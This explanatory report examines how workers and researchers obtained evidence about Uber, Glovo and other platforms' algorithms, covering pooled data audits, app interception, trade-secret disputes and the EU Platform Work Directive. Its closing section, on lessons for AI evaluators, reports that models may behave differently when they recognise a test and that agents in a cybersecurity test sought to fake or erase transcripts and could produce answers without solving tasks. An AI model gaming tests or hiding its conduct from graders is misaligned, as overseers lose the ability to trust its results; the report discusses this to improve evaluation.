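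The new answers depend on what Uber kept. At a hearing two days before he signed the order, Breyer questioned the company about its preservation of S-RAD, and the parties later agreed that it would reply by 15 May, according to a *Stipulation re Extension of Time to File Response re S-RAD Preservation* (2026). His questions don't imply that Uber had lost anything. If no score sheet is available for a trip, Uber has to explain why. If it didn't save the scores of the drivers it passed over, no expert can work out what the alternatives were.

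## What workers' pooled data and tests of the apps showed

Experts in the American cases depend on records that a court orders the company to hand over. Drivers in Europe can get some of Uber's records without a lawsuit, through access requests, but they can answer few of their questions from one person's file. Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* recounts how Brahim Ben Ali, the driver behind the French complaint against Uber, became suspicious when he saw others earning more than him, even when he spent eight or ten hours on the road. He asked Uber for his data, and by his account the company refused or sent only part of it. To find out why others earned more, he would have needed their records too.

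### Turning 258 access requests into an audit

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes data access requests for drivers who sign a document authorising it to request and receive their data. 258 British drivers volunteered their files, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers did not need Uber's permission to use the files for an algorithm audit, an examination of how an automated system behaves.

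Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems. The researchers worked out what the columns meant from Uber's guidance notes, then checked their interpretation against weekly earnings reports and with the drivers. They removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code.

The files had no trip identifier to link the fare in one table to the driver's payment in another, so the researchers matched them by timestamp. If a trip ended at 18:42 and a payment appeared at the same moment, they assumed the two belonged together and divided the payment by the fare to get the driver's share. This worked for ordinary trip payments but not for reimbursed tolls and similar charges, which they had to leave out.

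The driver's share of the fare could not be calculated for the year from February 2022 to February 2023. Until February 2022, a field called "original fare" held the price the passenger paid. Its meaning then changed, and Uber's commission charges disappeared from the payments table, just as the company was altering its contracts in response to the UK Supreme Court's ruling. The field went back to its old meaning in February 2023, when Uber introduced dynamic pay in London. The missing year would have been the best comparison because it came just before dynamic pay began. The data on pay and hours did not have this gap.

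Fifteen drivers met the researchers to discuss what to measure. One described a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber has since banned drivers from asking passengers what they paid, so a driver who checks even a single trip this way risks her account.

### Hourly pay fell, mostly because drivers waited longer

The researchers calculated hourly pay in two ways. One counts all the time a driver is logged in and available, as the London employment tribunal did. The other, Uber's, counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one. Neither subtracts the driver's costs, such as fuel and insurance.

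| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pay | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Both rows divide the same pay by different numbers of hours, so the ratio between them gives roughly the share of a driver's time that was busy. That share was about 60% before dynamic pay (22.20 ÷ 37.01) and about 53% afterwards, a drop from 24 busy hours to 21 in a 40-hour week. If it had stayed at 60%, hourly pay would have fallen by only about 66p. Longer waits account for the other £2.48 of the £3.14 drop.

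This makes it harder to attribute the whole fall to the new pay formula. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently taken on many more drivers, and one put the number at 10,000. With more drivers sharing the same passengers, each would wait longer under any formula. Uber has little reason to prevent longer waits, because it doesn't pay drivers for waiting time and passengers get a car sooner when more drivers are available.

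The researchers also looked at the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Average hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The group's average fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. (The paper describes this as a larger drop than the one for all drivers, which contradicts its own figures, though it may not have adjusted both for inflation.) The split is too lopsided to be explained by ordinary variation in individual drivers' pay, but a general fall in demand or an influx of new drivers could have caused it.

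The winners and losers had earned similar amounts before the change and did not differ clearly in hours or experience. The winners tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. Some drivers suspected that Uber's software gave them fewer offers after they refused one. One described wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The data fit that suspicion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that a driver who accepts the next trip spends less time waiting for another.

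### How a true average can hide a change

Before dynamic pay, Uber kept a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pay, the share varies from trip to trip. When journalists reported that Uber sometimes kept nearly half the fare, a spokesman replied that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share of fares had been stable for years.

The audit supports Uber's claim about the average, since the driver's mean share was still 75% after the change. But the median was 71%, and 46% of drivers kept an average share of 75% or more. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, while on others the driver received more than the passenger had paid, which helped raise the mean.

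Binns and colleagues also found that Uber's take rate was higher on more expensive trips. An invented example with two fares shows why this matters:

| | Flat take rate | Variable take rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uber keeps from a £10 fare | £2.50 (25%) | £1 (10%) |
| Uber keeps from a £40 fare | £10 (25%) | £16 (40%) |
| Average of the two rates | 25% | 25% |
| Uber keeps in total | £12.50 | £17 |
| Drivers receive in total | £37.50 | £33 |
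| Uber's share of all the money | 25% | 34% |

Uber could truthfully report an average take rate of 25% in both cases, but in the second it keeps £4.50 more and the drivers get £4.50 less. This is because averaging the rates gives both trips equal weight, although one involves four times as much money as the other.

The gap between the two measures has a simple formula. If *r* is the take rate on a trip and *f* is the fare, then:

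Uber's share of all fares = mean of *r* + covariance of *r* and *f* ÷ mean of *f*

The covariance measures how far Uber's percentage cut and the fare rise and fall together. Here it is 2.25 and the mean fare is £25, so Uber's share of the total fares is 0.25 + 2.25 ÷ 25, or 34%. If Uber took the same percentage of every fare, the covariance would be zero and its share of the total would equal its average rate. If it took 40% of the £10 fare and 10% of the £40 fare, the average rate would again be 25%, but Uber would keep only £8 of the £50, or 16%. Anyone checking a company's average take rate should therefore ask for the total it kept divided by the total passengers paid.

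In the drivers' data, the amount Uber kept per driver for each hour on a trip rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The researchers call this Uber's surplus, but it isn't profit, because Uber still has to pay its staff and other costs out of it. They attribute the rise to higher take rates on expensive trips.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison makes the earlier period look too favourable because it begins in 2020, when the commission in the data was still 20%. The paper also mentions no inflation adjustment for these amounts. British prices rose sharply between the two periods, and even a flat 25% commission would have brought in more pounds as fares went up. The link between fares and take rates is therefore better evidence than the 38% figure that the software's behaviour changed.

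Uber now gives drivers a weekly average take rate in the app, but it calculates the rate differently from the researchers. Suppose a trip costs £20, Uber gives the passenger a £4 discount, and the driver receives £14. The researchers would count Uber's take as £6, because Uber chose to give the discount. Uber subtracts the discount and would count £2. Uber's method is better for working out what the company earned, and the researchers' method is better for comparing the driver's pay with the price Uber set. A driver who sees only Uber's weekly percentage can't work out the researchers' figure from it.

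### Could drivers still predict what a trip would pay?

Experienced drivers learn which places and times pay well. To test whether that knowledge was still useful under dynamic pay, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another. They gave the model more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day.

The researchers scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. One trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023, meaning its squared errors were 55 times as large as those from always guessing the average. They concluded that dynamic pay had made pay hard to predict from earlier patterns.

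Their results are less consistent than this suggests. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data, so some old patterns still held. A score as extreme as −54 may mean that one of the variables changed its range or meaning, as the fare field had done, and made the model's predictions badly wrong. The pandemic also caused a model trained on 2019 data to score −0.05 on 2020 data, without any change to the pay formula.

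Dynamic pay also followed patterns. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data, so someone with a year of pooled data could have learned the new patterns. An individual driver has far fewer trips to learn from, and Uber can change the formula again at any time.

Uber may also be tailoring offers to individual drivers. Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive telling investors in February 2024 that the company was focused on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Records of completed trips are poor evidence on this point, because each trip has only one driver and its record doesn't show what Uber would have paid another driver for it.

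### What the volunteers' records can't establish

The 258 volunteers were a tiny share of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers. People who sign up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber may have had more trouble with the company than most, and their pay may have fallen further. The volunteers had a similar gender mix to other drivers but were somewhat younger. About 58% were under 40, compared with 52% in an earlier study based on Uber's own records and 32% of all private hire drivers.

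A bigger sample would not establish what dynamic pay caused. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed around the time Uber introduced it, and drivers may have changed how they worked in response. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pay on hourly earnings, waiting or predictability. A randomised comparison, which only Uber could run, would come much closer by keeping some drivers on the old rates while moving others in the same city to the new ones.

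The evidence on take rates is stronger because it depends less on outside conditions. A recession might leave drivers waiting longer, but it would not make a fixed 25% commission vary between trips.

### The drivers' claim for damages

In September 2026 the foundation WIE International brought its class action against Uber in the Amsterdam District Court. The foundation argues that Uber sets pay and assigns trips through automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR forbids. It also argues that Uber had no legal basis for training its models on drivers' data and unlawfully sent this data to the United States between August 2021 and November 2023. The foundation wants Uber to stop the automated decisions, destroy the personal data it used for the models, and compensate the drivers.

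The argument about Article 22 doesn't depend on what drivers earned, but the claim for lost income does, and for this the foundation commissioned a preliminary estimate from the consultancy Oxera. Its figures for hourly pay come from Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*:

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the dataset who lost income | 48% | 66.7% |
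| Their average loss per year | €7,508 | £5,337 |
| Their average fall in hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | €7.15 | £3.44 |
| Losses counted from | 2022 | 2021 |

The average losses include only drivers who lost income. In the Dutch dataset, 52% of drivers earned the same or more per hour. If those drivers' incomes had not changed, the average loss across the whole dataset would be about €3,600. If they had gained an average of about €6,900, there would be no overall loss.

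Drivers' earnings go up and down from year to year, so even if the new system had no overall effect, about half would be worse off by chance, and their average loss could be thousands of euros. The Dutch figure of 48% is close to that. The British figure is harder to attribute to chance, because the remaining third would have needed to gain about £10,700 a year each to make up for the losses.

The figure of £5,337 a year covers only drivers who lost income under dynamic pay, so it can't be used to estimate how dynamic pay affected Uber's UK drivers in general. Leaving out drivers who gained makes sense when calculating damages, because they have no lost income to claim.

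The claimant commissioned the estimate and supplied the data. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, the investment firm Innsworth Capital is funding the case and could receive up to 25% of a driver's compensation if Uber doesn't have to pay Innsworth's fee. None of this makes Oxera's calculations wrong, but a reader would want to know how Oxera estimated what drivers would have earned without dynamic pay. The Oxford audit only partly corroborates the estimate, because Worker Info Exchange recruited the audit's volunteers too, and the audit used a later starting date.

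Uber has defended dynamic pay by pointing to its stable average take rate. A stable take rate doesn't rule out a fall in hourly income, because a driver who keeps 75% of every fare still earns less if she gets fewer trips an hour. Uber could respond better by using its own records, which cover all the drivers in both countries. The latest public step in the case is the registered summons, so no court has yet tested Oxera's estimate.

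### Linking drivers' accounts in Colorado

American drivers have no general federal right to a copy of their data. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes another way of pooling it, which the researchers developed with a drivers' union in Colorado. The union had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023, and some organisers thought this was partly because the companies' lobbyists could cite internal data and the union could not.

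The researchers first proposed putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers objected that they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained. Instead, drivers linked their Uber accounts to FairFare, a web application, through Argyle, a payroll data company that collected their past trips and the passengers' fares. Two of the researchers checked the data by taking several rides together, one as the driver and the other as the passenger. Lyft's data did not include the passenger's fare, so the study covered only Uber.

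The union recruited 45 drivers, who shared 76,625 rides going back to 2017. Uber's average take rate was 30%. Surveyed drivers estimated it at 55%, but the actual rate for them was 33%. Pooled data can therefore correct workers' beliefs as well as companies' claims. Calacci and colleagues report that the organisers did not entirely welcome this, and that when the figures did not support their arguments, they looked for other data that matched what members had told them.

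The 30% figure is probably too high as an overall average, because the researchers removed rides on which Uber lost money. If three rides had take rates of 45%, 25% and −10%, for example, their average would be 20%, but removing the negative one would raise it to 35%. The Oxford researchers kept such rides, so the American figure doesn't establish that Uber takes more from drivers in Colorado than in Britain.

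The take rate also changed a lot over the eight years, peaking at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and falling to about 24% in 2024. Rides with surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, had an average take rate of 31%, almost the same as the 30% for all rides. But the most common rate was about 39% on surge rides and 27% on others, so drivers often missed out on part of the higher fare.

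Colorado passed a transparency law in 2024. Since February 2025, ride-hailing companies there have had to show the driver, after each trip, how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received. This gives drivers the two numbers that the Oxford team had to match by timestamp. The organisers believe that FairFare's data helped them negotiate, especially examples of rides on which Uber kept 80% or more. FairFare's researchers could not trace any wording in the law to their data. One of the researchers also worked part-time for the union, and the team suspected that the organisers were reluctant to criticise the project.

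### Watching what the Glovo app sent

Access requests return only what a company chooses to disclose. The day after a Glovo courier in Italy took part in a strike, he found that his account was gone, and the company blamed a technical error. *Reverse engineering per le masse* (Priori, 2024) reports that when his lawyer requested his data, Glovo replied that it had kept only his contract and registration details. Priori's research group, Reversing.works (formerly Tracking Exposed), decided to watch the app run to find out what data it collected.

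The group could not test the deactivated courier's account, so a volunteer lent the group a working one. The group installed the app on a clean Android device and left the device alone for 48 hours. It then used one kind of tool to insert code into the running app and record every time the app read the device's location, and another to intercept and decrypt the data passing between the app and the internet.

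In July 2021 the app read the device's location at 1:58 in the morning, when the volunteer was not on shift. It also sent coordinates to Braze, a company that sends marketing and other messages for businesses. In September 2022 the app would not connect to mParticle, another data company, while the group's interception tool was running, because the app checked the recipient's digital certificate and detected the tool. The researchers disabled the check and found that mParticle was also receiving the courier's location. Priori reports similar results from a third test in July 2023.

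One account is enough to prove that the app can collect location data outside working hours. It doesn't show how often this happened to other couriers, but they used the same app, and the group got similar results over three years. The group could not tell from the tests why the striking courier lost his account, which was the question that had started the work.

According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders*, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, rejected an informal warning in 2022 because the data were too old. Glovo released a new version of its app about once a week, so a finding from the previous summer might no longer have been true. In 2023, Reversing.works submitted new evidence in a technical report that the authority could check quickly. The Garante received a report about the app, apparently this one, on 7 July and inspected the company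 less than three weeks later.

According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the company told inspectors that the Google Maps component in the app collected couriers' positions on its own schedule, even between shifts, and that Glovo received this information but did not use it. The company also said that a bug in 2021 might have caused continuous tracking. That could explain the first test but not the similar results in 2022 and 2023.

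The researchers detected the coordinates by watching the traffic leaving the device, but the company's own systems did not readily reveal that they were being sent. When the inspectors looked at the app's server side, they saw Glovo sending Braze the couriers' email addresses, phone numbers and ID numbers, and sending mParticle only the ID number. The company acknowledged that software from these firms, built into the app, might send the firms other data too.

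The inspectors were better able to interpret what the researchers had found. The app's data included a "rating" of 4.5 that matched none of the scores Glovo showed its couriers. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reported this as a possible hidden score, and Glovo declined to comment. During the inspection, the company at first could not explain the field, then said that the number was left over from an old version of the app and that every courier now had the same default of 4.5. The inspectors looked up the field and saw 4.5, which fits that explanation, though checking other couriers' values would have been a better test.

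The inspectors also found a separate table of ratings, calculated from customers' feedback, that included couriers in Italy. Glovo said its system generated these ratings for Italian couriers but that it used them only in countries where work was organised differently. The researchers were therefore right that Glovo held a rating couriers could not see, but the 4.5 in the app was probably not that rating. Neither the researchers nor the inspectors showed that it affected anyone's work.

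The Garante took the group's findings into account when it fined Glovo's Italian company €5 million. Its decision also covered matters the tests had not examined. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the company said it would pay a reduced fine and not contest the corrective measures. A court is therefore unlikely to overturn the findings on tracking. Digital Freedom Fund gave the researchers a €44,500 grant for this work.

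The inspection record also gives the weights behind Glovo's excellence score, which no test of the app could have revealed because Glovo calculates the score on its own servers. In early 2023, a courier's score in Florence depended 45% on deliveries, 33% on customers' ratings, 17% on work at busy times and 5% on missed sessions. The weights differed from city to city. The unions in Palermo were still trying to get Glovo to disclose such weights in December 2025, more than a year after the Garante's decision.

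## What trade secrets, settlements and delay kept out of view

Italy's data protection authority published Glovo's scoring weights for Florence in a decision. In court, companies usually fight to keep such figures secret. Only some affected workers sue. Some cases end in a private settlement, and others take so long that the company has changed the software by the time a judge describes it.

### Trade secrets and the risk of helping fraudsters

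EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to protect it. The weights in a dispatch system could easily meet this definition. Under the GDPR's preamble, access requests should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them is no reason to refuse all information.

Uber and Ola told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that how their fraud detection worked was a trade secret, and that people who knew could get around it. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the London chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found withholding this information disproportionate compared with the harm of dismissing and disciplining workers without explanation. Dutch law lets a company refuse an access request to protect such interests only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Metikoš explains that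 withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could have disclosed part of the information.

Trade secrecy protects Uber from competitors that might copy its dispatch weights, but a competitor gains very little from one driver's fraud score. The argument that disclosure would help drivers cheat is strongest for exact limits, like the one on cancellation fees that a judge let Uber keep secret in October 2023. Once Uber had replaced that limit, however, the old one would be of little use to a cheat and could still help an innocent driver clear his name.

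### When a judge sees what the claimant can't

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice has since set out what should happen when a company says that an explanation would reveal its secrets. The case concerned the Austrian phone customer, known as CK, who had failed an automated credit check for a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the failed check.

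A clear explanation can still be wrong. A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what CK would need to check Dun & Bradstreet's explanation. The expert listed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. But the formula might be a trade secret, and the list might contain other people's data.

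The Court of Justice's procedure for such conflicts has four steps:

1. The person asks the company to explain an automated decision.
2. If the company believes that the answer contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the data protection authority or the court.
3. The authority or court weighs the person's interest in understanding and contesting the decision against the interests of the company and of anyone else whose data is involved.
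4. It decides how much the person may see, preferring a form of disclosure that doesn't harm the others' rights.

The third step has to take place in each case. An Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception.

For example, Uber could give the judge its limit on cancellation fees. The judge could then compare the limit with the driver's own figures and tell the driver roughly how far he had exceeded it, without disclosing the limit.

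Having a judge review the material in private is better than taking the company's word, but it depends on how well the judge understands the material. The procedure is also meant to decide how much the claimant may see, which is a narrower task than testing whether the software works. A judge reading a formula alone may not notice that it treats night work as suspicious, which a driver might see at once.

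Dutch courts have a partial solution in commercial disputes, called a confidentiality club. *Case law on Trade Secrets in The Netherlands*, an overview by the law firm CMS, describes a 2021 case in which a court in The Hague let lawyers, a patent attorney and one other person from each side see a confidential recipe and production process. The other person could not have a mainly commercial job. In a 2019 case, an appeal court limited access to one employee and one lawyer, and set a penalty payment for breaching secrecy. A drivers' union could use a similar arrangement to have its own data expert examine a fraud rule, as American experts do under protective orders, but the public would still learn only what the judge put in the ruling.

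### The face checks that no tribunal tested

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier of African descent, began delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. According to Manjang, he learned by email at 9:13 pm on 30 April 2021 that Uber had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Almost three hours later, he received a message that he had failed a facial recognition check. He replied that the algorithm seemed to be racist and asked for a person to look at his photos. The next day Uber confirmed its decision, citing "continued mismatches".

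Manjang sued for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. In November 2021 Uber gave the tribunal a quite different explanation, which the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) summarises. Uber's couriers could choose whether a computer or a person compared their selfie with their profile photo. Uber stated that Manjang had completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021:

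| Type of check | Number | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 36 | 0 |
| Human | 7 | 1 |

According to Uber, reviewers had rejected a selfie from 1 December 2020, which required at least two of three reviewers to agree. Uber said its systems then flagged four attempts to log in to the account on 28 and 29 April 2021, because their times and locations suggested that more than one person might be using it. It said these flags triggered the deactivation and that facial recognition software played no part in it.

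Uber admitted that its support staff had sent Manjang standard replies, had no access to the records of his face checks, and had not passed his complaint to the right team. An agent told him that Uber had reviewed his account, but Uber could not establish what review, if any, had taken place. Uber restored his account on 16 September 2021 without telling him. James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange claimed in an ADCU press release that Uber did this after Manjang had filed his case, but Uber's date is about two weeks earlier.

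If Uber's log was accurate, the case is poor evidence that the software was biased and better evidence that the human review was bad. Uber later recovered the rejected selfie and concluded that, although dark, it probably showed Manjang. But one failure is too little evidence to compare human reviewers with the software. If a single failure fell at random among the 43 checks, it would be one of the seven human checks about one time in six. The software's 36 passes don't prove that it was reliable for him either, because software that wrongly rejected him 8% of the time would still pass him 36 times in a row about one time in 20.

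Manjang's lawyers said the log was incomplete because it left out photos he had submitted that the app had not accepted. Carlo Bruschetti, a witness for Uber, replied that unclear photos like these did not count as failures and could not lead to deactivation. Manjang amended his claim to allege that the human checks were discriminatory too, and that Uber made him take more selfies than his white colleagues.

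In February 2022 his lawyers requested evidence that could have settled much of this: the pass rates for computer and human checks, the ethnic makeup and training of the reviewers, and the reasons for the deactivation and its later reversal. Uber provided some material in March, including records that it said supported its account, and in April it sent what it described as all the photos from his checks since 2020. It also argued that it had no duty to disclose anything at that stage.

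The tribunal refused to dismiss Manjang's claim in July 2022 and largely confirmed that decision after another hearing in September 2023. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) records that a judge had by then set deadlines for full disclosure and scheduled a 17-day final hearing for November 2024. The law firm BCLP notes in *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) that the parties settled in late March 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased. Manjang's lawyers may have received more documents than the public has seen.

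Personnel Today reported that Uber paid an Uber Eats courier an undisclosed sum and that "ethnically-biased facial recognition technology" had led to his suspension. The second statement presents an allegation as a finding. In *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, more carefully referred to allegations that the checks were discriminatory.

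Settling was probably sensible for both sides. Manjang received money, and BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports that he still works for Uber Eats. Uber's witnesses avoided days of questioning. Other couriers, who would have benefited most from a ruling, had no say in the settlement.

Outside funding from the commission and ADCU helped one courier keep a case against Uber going for two and a half years, but the case didn't produce a ruling. Union claims may be more likely to produce one, because a union often wants a public finding more than money. The Bologna unions, for example, still wanted a declaration after Deliveroo had stopped using its scores.

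### How old the findings were

Several of the main findings describe practices that had ended, or had at least changed, before the decision came out:

| Practice | End of the period examined | Decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveroo's booking scores in Italy | November 2020 | December 2020 | 2 months |
| Glovo's app sending locations while closed | August 2023 | November 2024 | 15 months |
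| Sheri Lederman's growth score in New York | Summer 2014 | May 2016 | Almost 2 years |
| Uber's automated deactivations | 2022 | August 2026 | About 4 years |
| Uber's London app | 2016 | February 2021, after three appeals | More than 4 years |

Because these gaps are counted from the end of the conduct, they understate how long some workers waited. Uber was deactivating drivers automatically by 2018, so some drivers waited eight years for the regulator's decision.

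Software changes much faster than lawsuits progress. At Glovo's pace of about one new app version a week, roughly 65 versions could have appeared in the 15 months before the Italian decision. A company may also change a practice because workers have sued over it, as Deliveroo may have done. Such a change is good for the workers, but the eventual ruling then describes a system no longer in use.

An old finding can still be useful if the company has kept the same basic design. If a platform still ranks couriers by attendance and lets the highest-ranked book first, the Bologna ruling remains relevant even if the formula has changed. But a finding about a specific threshold goes out of date as soon as the company changes it.

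Evidence can also be lost during delays. When Uber reconsidered Manjang's deactivation in September 2021, it said his rejected selfie from the previous December was no longer available to view for privacy reasons. Uber later recovered the photo, but that might not be possible in another courier's case. Although companies have good reasons to delete pictures of people's faces, no one can check whether a reviewer was right without them.

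Much of the delay comes from arguments about procedure. Uber applied to have Manjang's claim dismissed in November 2021, and the tribunal was still hearing arguments about the application 22 months later. In the Austrian case, a court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a proper explanation. The company provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, decided that she had already received enough. She went back to court, and in 2022 the Austrian court referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice suspended the case for 14 months to wait for its own ruling in SCHUFA. By the time it answered, more than five years had passed since the original order, and the case still had to return to the court in Vienna.

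Courts' usual remedy is a daily penalty, like the one Uber faced in Amsterdam. A penalty can speed up compliance with an order, but it doesn't shorten the years it takes to get one.

### The workers who never sue

To sue, workers have to notice the harm, believe that they can prove it, and find a lawyer or a union before the deadline, which is ordinarily three months for a British discrimination claim like Manjang's. Lawsuits are therefore likely to overrepresent deactivations, which drivers notice immediately, and underrepresent dispatch, where a driver who gets slightly fewer offers may never find out.

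This makes the number of successful cases a bad guide to how often software makes mistakes. Suppose two platforms each close 10,000 accounts:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts closed wrongly | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share of those workers who sue and win | 5% | 0.5% |
| Successful claims | 10 | 10 |

One platform could make ten times as many mistakes as another and still have a similar court record, if its workers are poorer, less unionised or more afraid of losing their other accounts, and so less likely to sue. Settlements distort the record further, because a company can pay to end the cases with the most damaging evidence and fight the ones it expects to win.

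If Uber's reviewers rejected a genuine photo of Manjang, that case shows that its human checks could fail in this way, but not how often they did. The Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021) reports that the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain accused Uber of using an algorithm that was five times more likely to cause the dismissal of darker-skinned workers. The union said that hundreds of drivers and couriers had lost their livelihoods. Testing the ratio would require the number of checks and wrongful failures for all workers, by skin colour. The union's own files can't provide this, because a union hears mainly from members who failed a check.

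Surveys reach some of the people who never sue. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Platforms later cleared nearly half of these workers, or about one in seven of all respondents. The survey is much better evidence than a handful of lawsuits of how common wrongful deactivation is, but it has biases too. People who have lost an account may be more likely to respond, and a worker usually can't tell whether software or an employee closed it. Innocent workers who gave up without appealing would not appear among those cleared.

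The more reliable remedy is to obtain records about everyone, as an inspector can. The workers' pooled files were a partial remedy because they included many drivers who had not sued, but every driver in them had volunteered.

### What the Platform Work Directive would change

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is meant to make some of this information available without a lawsuit. Its main duties on algorithmic management fall into three groups.

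Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their automated decisions and consult workers' representatives before changing the systems. Haász adds that the directive bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

Article 10 requires human oversight of automated decisions. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how these decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. It must have enough staff to do this, with the competence, training and authority to override the software. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account.

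Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of significant decisions. If a platform restricts or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

Article 21 requires member states to let courts and other competent authorities order a platform to disclose relevant evidence under its control. Courts must be able to order this even if the evidence is confidential, and must have effective ways to protect it. This could bring European procedure somewhat closer to American discovery, though a judge still has to decide what is relevant.

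Under the directive, a platform can't defeat a request just by calling its weights a trade secret, and workers' representatives should know enough about the system to ask for the right records. But protective measures may still keep the evidence from the public and from workers at other companies.

It does much less about settlements. A courier in Manjang's position could still accept money before a hearing, and the evidence in the case could stay private. He would at least have been entitled to written reasons on the day he lost his account, rather than a new explanation almost seven months later. (Britain has left the EU, so the directive wouldn't have helped him in practice.)

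The two-week deadline for reviews addresses delay for a worker who wants her account back, but it doesn't shorten appeals. A platform may meet the deadline with a bad answer and then spend years defending that answer in court.

The regular evaluations are the most promising answer to selection because they should cover workers who never complain. Their value depends on what platforms measure. A platform could report how many accounts it closed and how many it restored on appeal, without checking a random sample of the remaining closures for mistakes. The directive doesn't require such a check, and the platform carries out the evaluation itself. The rules also don't cover Amazon's warehouse employees or schoolteachers, who don't work through a platform.

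Only four of the 27 member states had written the directive into national law by the 2 December 2026 deadline. A directive binds governments, so workers in the other states generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country passes a law. Haász reports that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Stawiska reports that unions fear some governments will use the process to weaken existing labour laws. The Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive protecting whistle-blowers.

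## What evaluators of AI systems could take from these procedures

People who evaluate advanced AI systems are in much the same position as Uber's drivers before they sued. They want to know how a system behaves, but the company that built it holds most of the evidence and decides what to release. The drivers could go to court, but AI evaluators usually have no legal right to the evidence and have to negotiate for it.

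### Why test results are weak evidence on their own

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide what access outsiders get to the most capable models, and often let them only send questions and read the answers. A developer may also update the model during an evaluation, or substitute a weaker one without notice when its servers are busy.

Some developers invite outsiders to evaluate their systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Two months later the company named four organisations whose staff would work on its premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce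 stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem the drivers didn't have. Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

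A cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 is an extreme example of how badly scores alone can mislead. It involved agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of them read the published paper about the test and wrongly concluded that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fake or erase parts of the transcripts. They had already worked out how to generate the answers without solving the tasks, so they could have got perfect scores by cheating.

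### Making the developer prove its claim

Five procedures from the workers' cases could help with these problems. METR, Transluce and OpenAI don't say they borrowed their arrangements from litigation, so the parallels are inferred from the cases.

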